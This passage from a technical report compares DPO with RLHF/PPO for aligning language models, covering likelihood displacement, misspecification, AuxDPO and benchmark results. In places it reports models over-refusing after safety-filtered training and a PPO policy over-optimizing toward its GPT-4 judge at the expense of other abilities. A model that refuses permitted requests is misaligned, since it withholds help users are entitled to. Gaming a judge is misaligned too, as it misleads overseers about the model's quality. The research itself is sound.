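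An attempt to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often had the opposite effect. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Both chat models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals also dropped on held-out prompts. Most of the training had compared one refusal with another, much like "No" with "Never", and probability had moved to compliance.

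A common fix is to add a fine-tuning term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss, where $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. The two cases at the start then have different losses, because the new term is $7\alpha$ larger when the chosen answer's log-ratio is −5 than when it is +2. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), also counts the chosen answer's log probability separately from the margin.

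In the refusal experiment, adding a fine-tuning term stopped the drop, but refusal rates rose more when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when they kept more. The drawback is that this filter discards at least 85% of the data. The researchers also saw no displacement with human-labeled pairs from a varied set of models. That fits the Olmo 3 recipe, which relies on a strong contrast within each pair.

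Displacement is often harmless. DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants without any of these repairs, and a falling probability can even be correct. If both answers in a pair are bad, both should become less likely. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, observe that a training algorithm can't tell this case from one where both answers are good, because the pair records only an order. They add a rating gap $g$, an estimate of how much better the chosen answer is. One of their losses, ML-RDPO, is

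$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) + \frac{(g - \beta h)^2}{2V},$$

where $h$ is now the difference between the two log-ratios and $V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings. If two refusals have almost the same rating, the squared term holds the margin close to zero, so training stops driving them apart. A second loss, RDPO, requires a larger margin where the rating gap is larger. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model and ML-RDPO came next, ahead of DPO, IPO and SimPO. Both losses still depend only on differences, however. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 cost the same as +2 and −3 here too, so rating gaps may make displacement less likely without ruling it out.

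### Answers that appear in no pair

DPO can also put probability on answers that don't appear in the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and a single pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
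| RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two answers the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, however the policy divides the remaining probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$. A policy that gives the unseen answer $y_3$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ 10% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its optimal policy only reweights the reference probabilities, and an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

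The case is part of the proof of a more general theorem. Every policy that RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on it, but some policies that minimize the loss cannot be produced by RLHF. The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, because the best policy for a reward model has an implicit reward that fits the pairs as well as the reward model does. So if the reward model has a flaw that RLHF would exploit, the solutions of DPO include a policy with the same flaw.

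The example depends heavily on the zero in the reference probabilities. A real language model gives every answer some probability, and the equivalence proof of Rafailov and colleagues assumes this. If we change the reference probabilities to 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, RLHF can also get arbitrarily close to the bad policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires only a reward model that scores $y_3$ about 0.77 above $y_1$. The data can't exclude such a model, because the one pair carries no information about $y_3$.

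RLHF and DPO still differ in how training proceeds. In RLHF, once the policy starts to generate $y_3$, that answer appears among the samples, so the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. At a probability of 0.9, each sampled $y_3$ incurs a penalty of about 0.61, so the policy will reach that probability only if the reward model's error is large enough to outweigh the penalty. DPO computes probabilities only for the two answers in the pair, so if the probability of $y_3$ rises as a side effect, no term in the loss pushes it back down.

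Xu and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with eight prompts, eight possible answers, and pairs that covered only some of the combinations. Both DPO and the learned reward model overrated answers that the pairs had left out. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best answer to each prompt, even though it trained against the flawed reward model. This one artificial setup illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often the problem occurs in language models.

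Theory gives a similar picture of when DPO is safe. Viano and colleagues quote a bound for DPO trained on $N$ pairs. With high probability, its policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\, R^2 e^{4R} \log |\Pi|}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares the probabilities under those policies with the probabilities under whatever process wrote the answers in the dataset. If some policy can favor an answer that this process never produces, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The exponential is also unwelcome. Raising $R$ from 1 to 2 means that the same guarantee needs about 220 times as many pairs.

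The natural fix is to train on pairs that resemble what the policy now writes, for instance by periodically sampling new answers from it and having a judge compare them. Xu and colleagues found that DPO improved on real preference data when they narrowed the gap between the pairs and the model's own outputs. However, sampling new answers brings back some of the work that DPO was meant to avoid.

### Rewards that the policy cannot express

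In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) assume unlimited comparisons and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss. Even then, DPO can make a model worse than its starting point, because a policy with a limited number of parameters can express only some implicit rewards. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth.

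In that situation DPO settles for the closest fit. For every pair of answers $a$ and $a'$, let $n_{a,a'}$ be the number of comparisons between them, $p^*$ the true chance that judges prefer $a$, and $p_\theta$ the chance according to the policy's implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

If some policy matches all the true preferences, every term can be zero at once and the counts make no difference. If no policy does, an error on a frequent comparison is weighted more heavily than an error on a rare one. The result then depends on which answers the developers compared most often, even if every comparison is accurate.

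Their example has three answers with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model is the policy at $\theta = 0$, which picks each answer a third of the time and has an expected reward of 2. Up to a constant, the policy's implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Raising the first answer's implicit reward lowers the second's by the same amount, so the policy can't rank both of the better answers above the worst one.

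Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Judges prefer answer 1, whose reward is higher by 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta$ to about 1, which makes $\theta$ about 0.1 when $\beta = 10$. The best answer is now the least likely of the three, and expected reward has fallen to about 1.97. The table shows DPO's results at the same $\beta$ with other mixtures of comparisons.

| Most comparisons are between | $\theta$ | Probabilities of answers 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | After KL penalty |
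|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 0.27, 0.40, 0.33 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| All pairs equally | −0.04 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model would choose a $\theta$ of about −0.05, regardless of how the comparisons were distributed. DPO comes close in two of the rows. When comparisons between 2 and 3 dominate, DPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction, but so far that the penalty outweighs the gain.

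A $\beta$ of 10 keeps the policy very near the reference model, so the changes are small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a more typical value in practice, the same data would push $\theta$ to 10. The policy would then almost always give the second-best answer, for an expected reward of 2, while RLHF would almost always give the best one, for a reward of nearly 3.

In this example, an inferior answer gains probability and a better one loses it. This is worse than likelihood displacement, in which both answers of a pair become less likely but their order improves. Wide coverage doesn't prevent the failure either, since the reference model gives all three answers the same probability.

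The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number $\delta$ and adds it to the answer's implicit reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l \big).$$

Without constraints, these offsets could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the policy RLHF produces. Near the reference model, that policy depends on the reward only through the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all answers. If the sum is zero when the offsets replace $r(y)$, adding them to the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

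In the example, the gradients for the three answers are 1, −1 and 0, so the restriction amounts to $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. The true rewards then split exactly:

$$(2, 3, 1) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (2.5,\, 2.5,\, 1).$$

The first part is an implicit reward that the policy can express, with $\beta\theta = -0.5$. At $\beta = 10$, this gives $\theta = -0.05$, which is RLHF's solution. The second part is a permitted set of offsets. Because the fit is now perfect, the number of comparisons of each kind no longer affects it.

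Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from fields such as law, chemistry and mathematics. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on pairs made from part of MMLU-Pro, with the right option as the chosen answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback (%) | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro pairs (%) |
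|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO's advantage is largest when the training data differ from the test data. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in several subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38% to 33% with DPO but rose to 47% with AuxDPO. In a separate test of whether models gave right answers higher scores than wrong ones, AuxDPO also beat DPO on two smaller models, although IPO did better than both in one setting. When the researchers trained only a model's last layers, which limits the rewards it can express, AuxDPO still clearly outperformed DPO, as the theory predicts.

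The algorithm in these tests differs somewhat from the one in the theory. The proofs require a large $\beta$ and allow an offset for every possible answer, of which there are far more than the model has parameters. A real dataset contains far fewer answers than the model has parameters, so perhaps only offsets of zero satisfy the restriction exactly, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models the implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. The gains in the table are sizable, but they come from the inventors' own experiments, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement the theory explains.

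### When DPO has the advantage

In the three-answer example, RLHF succeeds only because its reward model can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1. If the reward model were as limited as the policy, it would learn the same wrong reward from the same comparisons. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyze each combination of reward model and policy limits. They too assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and they measure success by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

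| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

A small example illustrates both of the one-sided cases. Answers 1 and 2 have a reward of 1, and answer 3 has a reward of 0. Suppose first that the policy is limited to the one-parameter form from the previous example, where making answer 1 more likely makes answer 2 less likely. If all pairs are compared equally often, the comparisons of answers 1 and 3 push $\theta$ up and those of answers 2 and 3 push it down just as hard, so DPO stays at the reference model, with a reward of 0.67. RLHF can train the policy to give one of the good answers nearly every time, which at $\beta = 0.1$ yields 0.89 after the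 penalty. Gopalan and colleagues regard this case as degenerate because of its symmetry, and point out that DPO ends up below the reference model in their own example.

DPO does better when the limitation is on the reward model instead of the policy. Suppose the score of answer 3 must lie halfway between the scores of the other two, while the policy can be any distribution. The reward model that best fits the comparisons then gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF stays at the reference model, with a value of 0.67. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, and it learns to divide its answers evenly between the two good ones, which raises the value to 0.96.

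When neither the policy nor the reward model is adequate, but the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can, DPO and RLHF give identical results. Online DPO, which trains on pairs sampled afresh from the current policy, can then beat both. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is limited but the reward model is good, RLHF can still outperform online DPO, even when online DPO uses a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

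Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be misspecified more easily than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has a harder target. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while an optimal policy has to give every token a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{q/\beta}$. At the last token, $q$ is the reward of the answer. At any earlier token, $q$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{q/\beta}$ over the tokens that the reference model might write next. So the policy has to encode how the reference model is likely to continue from every point, as well as what makes an answer good. In practice, though, reward models have often been much smaller than the policies they train, which might make them more likely to be misspecified. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

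The harder target can also mean that DPO needs more data, even when both models are adequate. In a task constructed to show this, an answer has two tokens, each with $d$ features, and only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward. A reward model can take advantage of this simplicity, but the policy can't, because its target for the first token also depends on what the reference model would write second, which can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, DPO's average squared error on the reward gaps in the data is at least of order $d/n$, provided that $n$ is at least of order $d^2$. The reward model's error can be as low as order $k \log d / n$.

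With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and a million pairs, these come to 0.001 for DPO and 0.00007 for the reward model, leaving out constants. The lower figure is for an estimator that considers only rewards with at most $k$ active features, and finding the best such reward generally means searching through a huge number of combinations. For a method that is practical to compute, the proven bound is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or about 0.008 here, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The practical method's bound is weaker than the DPO bound whenever there are enough pairs for the DPO bound to apply. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for the impractical estimator, and only for answers of two tokens.

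The same paper reports experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. The weakened policy had the first half of its layers frozen, and the weakened reward model had only its last block and output layer trained. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was weakened. Online DPO won when the reward model was weakened, with either a full or a weakened policy. A separate test fitted a reward model and a DPO policy to the same 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and compared how well each had learned the preferences. The reward model did better relative to the DPO policy as the number of pairs shrank, which supports the argument about data even though the practical bound doesn't prove it.

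## How DPO and reinforcement learning compare on alignment tasks

In theory, neither DPO nor RLHF is better in general, so the choice between them has to rest on measured results. Researchers ran the best-known comparisons in 2023 and 2024, on alignment tasks such as summarizing, helpful conversation and avoiding harmful answers. The scores are out of date, because the models had at most 34 billion parameters and developers have since replaced them several times. The comparisons are still useful because each one tested something the previous one had left open, and researchers since 2025 have tried to explain the pattern that emerged.

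### DPO's early lead

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. The same classifier sorted the model's own continuations into preference pairs. This gave DPO close to ideal conditions, since the preferences matched the true reward and the reference model wrote both answers in each pair.

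A policy can usually earn more reward by moving further from the reference model, so a comparison of rewards alone would favor whichever method had the weaker penalty for doing so. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted reward against KL divergence, measuring both every 100 steps in 22 training runs with various methods and settings. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly and so avoided the errors of a learned reward model. Since DPO and PPO optimize the same objective, that version of PPO must have stopped well short of the best policy, although the researchers had tuned its settings. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimizes well, but it doesn't show how well PPO can do.

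The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained model, while DPO's fell much less. When the models summarized news articles instead of Reddit posts, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

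Human judges who compared DPO and PPO summaries side by side preferred DPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when told to consider conciseness as well as coverage of the important points, but only 47% of the time when told to consider coverage alone. Changing the prompt moved the result by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between the methods in the main test. Preferences between two decent summaries are noisy, and GPT-4 agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, so it wasn't an unusually bad judge.

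For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried a public one that another group had trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used best-of-128 sampling instead, which generates 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat this with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer. Best-of-128 gives a reasonable estimate of what a reward model can achieve, but it isn't PPO, so the dialogue result doesn't show whether DPO or PPO is the better training method.

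### A stronger PPO

Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO had performed worse because people were running it badly. They rescaled the advantages within each batch to keep the size of the updates steady, and they raised the batch size from 64 to 512. They also let the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of the policy's parameters, so that the penalty no longer kept the policy close to its starting point.

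These changes determined whether PPO helped or hurt a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems. The fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Plain PPO cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, the larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference raised it to 44.4%.

The three changes to PPO made little difference on dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which Rafailov and colleagues had also used. A reward model not used in training scored plain PPO at 0.706, the improved version at 0.718, DPO at 0.611, and the fine-tuned starting model at 0.532. Even plain PPO beat DPO, which suggests that the public model in the 2023 experiment was a poor example of PPO.

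GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's for 42 queries, preferred DPO's for 30, and gave no consistent verdict on the other 28. With only 100 queries, this is weak evidence by itself, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. But human judges also favored PPO, by 45 to 29, and the reward model gave PPO higher scores, so the evidence leans toward PPO.

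Xu and colleagues also tested iterated DPO, which is semi-online in this report's terms. In each round the current policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs with the latest policy as its reference. Iterated DPO scored 0.678 on HH-RLHF, much closer to PPO, and GPT-4 preferred PPO to it by only 36 to 28.

The next comparison used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. A safe answer always ranked above an unsafe one, and the more helpful of two safe answers ranked higher. In the main results, PPO had a safety rate of 99.5% and DPO 95.8%, and PPO was far ahead on helpfulness. However, the two runs used different data. PPO trained on all the pairs, while the researchers trained DPO only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, after an extra round of fine-tuning on safe answers.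 An appendix gives the results for both methods on each version of the data.

| Training pairs | DPO, safe answers (%) | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe answers (%) | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8 | −1.62 | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | +2.46 | 92.6 | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 | 94.9 | −8.04 |

A reward model scores helpfulness relative to the model that SafeRLHF's developers released. On the most heavily filtered data, DPO was slightly safer than PPO and much more helpful. Every remaining pair compared a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the data no longer rewarded helpfulness, and a refusal is always safe. PPO learned to favor refusals more strongly than DPO did and often declined to answer at all. The filter therefore accounts for part of the large helpfulness gap in the headline results.

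PPO still has a clear advantage in the first two rows, and the first is the most informative. The full dataset contains many pairs of unsafe answers, with one labeled better. DPO can't learn from such a pair that both answers are bad. A reward model is also trained on the pairs with safe answers, so it can learn a scale on which both unsafe answers score low. PPO then applies that scale to whatever the policy writes. Iterated DPO, which also gets its labels from a reward model, reached a 99.7% safety rate by its second round, but its helpfulness stayed near −3.

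The gaps between DPO and reinforcement learning were widest on code. CodeContests is a harder set of competition problems. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, tests them on the examples in the problem statement, and submits ten.

| Method (34-billion-parameter model) | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, interview (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
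| DPO on fixed pairs | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

PPO needed no learned reward model here. On APPS, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and Xu and colleagues set up CodeContests in a similar way. This would now be called RLVR, so the table doesn't compare DPO with RLHF.

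The fixed pairs for CodeContests consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The policy hadn't written any of these programs, and they may have differed greatly from its own. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code. This failure looks like an extreme case of likelihood displacement, although Xu and colleagues didn't measure which outputs gained probability.

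The comparison was fairer to iterated DPO. On APPS, the starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and the researchers labeled them with the same tests that supplied PPO's reward. For many problems all five programs failed, so they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. Pairs for hard problems therefore typically contrasted someone else's program with one of the model's own. DPO can learn to tell the two apart by style without getting any better at solving the problem.

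PPO also trained for longer. It ran for 16 passes over the problems, generating new programs each time, and the researchers kept the version that did best on validation problems. DPO ran for only one pass because its results were already getting worse. The researchers tried several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, but neither change made much difference on APPS. This is a fair comparison of two complete recipes as people might have used them in 2024, and it shows that fixed pairs from another source can badly damage a programming model. It can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored slightly below plain fine-tuning at all three levels of APPS.

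### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave both methods the same labeled pairs. They started from Tulu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. For each of five datasets, they trained a reward model for PPO on the dataset and then ran PPO on prompts from that same dataset. They tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

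| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
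| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO has a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points overall. Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, though it is small compared with the differences between datasets. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beats PPO trained on any of the other four, so a developer with mediocre data would have gained more from better data than from switching algorithms.

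PPO beat DPO by an average of 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, apparently without much regard for safety. The model trained on that data with PPO kept more of its original caution than the one trained with DPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods were less than a point apart on safety, with PPO ahead on Stack Exchange and DPO ahead on the rest. PPO's average lead of 2.9 points on coding is more consistent across datasets. DPO made the model worse at coding than its starting point on three of the five datasets, while PPO never did. PPO also led by 1.3 points on reasoning, but most of this came from one dataset, and it trailed by 2.5 points on truthfulness.

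Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning when given a math problem, even without examples of this. They suggest this may explain the reasoning gain. This is plausible because under PPO the policy can try a worked solution and be rewarded if the reward model scores the result highly. DPO can only encourage worked solutions if enough of the chosen answers already contain them.

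To measure the effect of data more broadly, they ran DPO on 14 datasets. Average scores ranged from 51.5, for a later set of Chatbot Arena votes, to 61.0, for UltraFeedback. The best datasets raised instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points, but none of the 14 changed factual knowledge much. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and averaging these ratings worked better than using a single overall score. The quality of the answers mattered much less than how reliably the labels picked out the better one. With 10,000 pairs in each case, answers from the strongest models in UltraFeedback gave an average of 57.3, those from the middle group 58.1, and those from the weakest 57.5.

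Improving the reward model raised the policy's average score only slightly. A reward model with 70 billion parameters was clearly better than one with 13 billion at choosing among 16 sampled answers. Selecting answers with the larger model raised the starting model's average by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But after PPO training, the policy's overall average was 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller. Most of the improvement was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

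PPO can also use prompts without written answers, since the policy generates its own. Ivison and colleagues took prompts from GSM8K's training set and used the larger reward model to score the policy's solutions. Accuracy rose to 62%, from 46% for the starting model. Adding math and coding prompts to the mix did not improve general ability. A smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse with new kinds of prompts, presumably because it couldn't score the answers accurately. Extra prompts are therefore useful only where the reward model is accurate.

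In the same experiments, Ivison and colleagues also trained with PPO for three passes instead of one. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K peaked after the first pass, and scores on a test of following exact instructions, such as a minimum word count, peaked halfway through that pass. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. GPT-4 had supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval 2, so the policy was learning to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly at the expense of other abilities. A comparison of DPO and PPO that relies on GPT-4 alone could easily favor the method that does this more.

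### Fresh answers and old ones

DPO and PPO differ in their losses, in whether they use a reward model, and in whether the policy trains on its own new answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the last difference by using the IPO loss in every run. The offline runs trained on fixed pairs of answers. In the online runs, the policy wrote two new answers at each step and a preference model picked the better one. They had trained the preference model on the same pairs, so the online runs had no additional human judgments.

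Tang and colleagues replaced the human judges with a model so they could detect over-optimization, in which a policy keeps improving on the measure it trains on but gets worse on the true one. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original data, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated its judgments as the truth. The policies and the preference model for online training had only 770 million parameters each.

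One study compared online and offline training by plotting win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy on four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. With both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the offline runs over-optimized even without a reward model. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset, although by less on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. It did so with a single configuration, while the offline results came from a search over settings.

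In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues made the same kind of plot, but found that DPO did better than the online method. The two results are compatible. In Rafailov's film-review task, the pairs came from the starting model and covered a narrow range of text, and the online method was a PPO implementation that fell short of its own optimum. Tang and colleagues used the same loss for their online and offline methods, so a badly tuned algorithm can't explain the gap they found.

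They then tested five explanations for it. One was coverage, meaning that an online run sees a greater variety of answers. They saved every pair that an online run had produced, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, the saved data reproduces the online run exactly, because the loss and the starting point are the same. In shuffled order, it was little better than the ordinary fixed dataset, although light shuffling did no harm. So a pair seems to be most useful while the policy still writes answers like the ones in it. On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled data came close to the online result.

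Another explanation was that the answers in fixed datasets are too poor. Tang and colleagues replaced them with answers from a fully trained online policy with a very high win rate, but offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one answer in each pair. A strong contrast between the two answers didn't help much if both came from policies far from the starting model. This conflicts with the Olmo 3 recipe, where other models write both answers and the contrast is supposed to matter most. The policies here were thousands of times smaller than today's largest models and were trained with IPO, so the finding may not carry over.

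The third possible explanation was that offline policies write worse answers because they rank pairs poorly, even though DPO and IPO train them to rank pairs correctly. The preference model was more accurate than the offline policies, at 70% to 90% on its training data. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while online policies ranked slightly fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. Within the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with answer quality.

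Likelihood displacement helps to explain how a policy's ability to rank answers can differ from its ability to write them. The probability of the chosen answers fell in all the runs, and fell most in the offline ones, so offline training made the policy good at ranking answers that it was becoming less likely to write. In online training, the policy currently produces both answers in a pair, so changing their relative probability directly changes what it writes. As the policy changes, little in the training keeps it ranking the old pairs correctly. Even the online policies were no better than chance at ranking pairs of their own answers. The optimal policy for a given reward could rank such pairs correctly, so all the policies were probably far from optimal.

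Tang and colleagues also tested whether the problem lies in losses that raise one answer's probability while lowering another's, by switching to plain fine-tuning on the better of two answers. The online advantage remained on two of the three datasets and vanished on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as real online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of a rejected answer. Lowering the probability of an answer that the policy no longer writes gains nothing, and the freed probability may go to a worse answer.

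The last explanation was model size. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on fixed pairs shrank only slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank faster on two of the three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the online advantage in larger models. The exceptions mean that each of the five explanations is at least partly right, but none accounted for the whole gap.

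### What a reward model can add

The online advantage is puzzling because the online runs had no extra information. The reward model learns from the same human judgments that DPO uses, so its scores for new answers can't add anything about human preferences that wasn't in the original data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds regardless of how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

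They tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned model, on the same preference pairs. They used DPO for the online runs too, to rule out differences between DPO and PPO as an explanation for the results. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. This is closer to semi-online than to fully online training, because the policy wrote its summaries in one round before training on them.

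With the same number of updates, training on the new pairs produced better summaries than training on the original ones, as rated by GPT-4o. This was true even though Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. A round of online DPO, with no new human labels, also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. A second pass through the original pairs did not have the same effect. The reward model had evidently learned something from the data that the policy had not.

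Several familiar explanations fit these results badly. The KL penalty was the same in every run, so a failure of regularization can't fully explain the results. If new samples helped simply by making optimization easier, more of them should help more, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. Reward models may be better at using varied data, but that wouldn't explain why a round of online DPO still improved on offline DPO when the human pairs were replaced with a narrow set, in which the starting model had written both answers.

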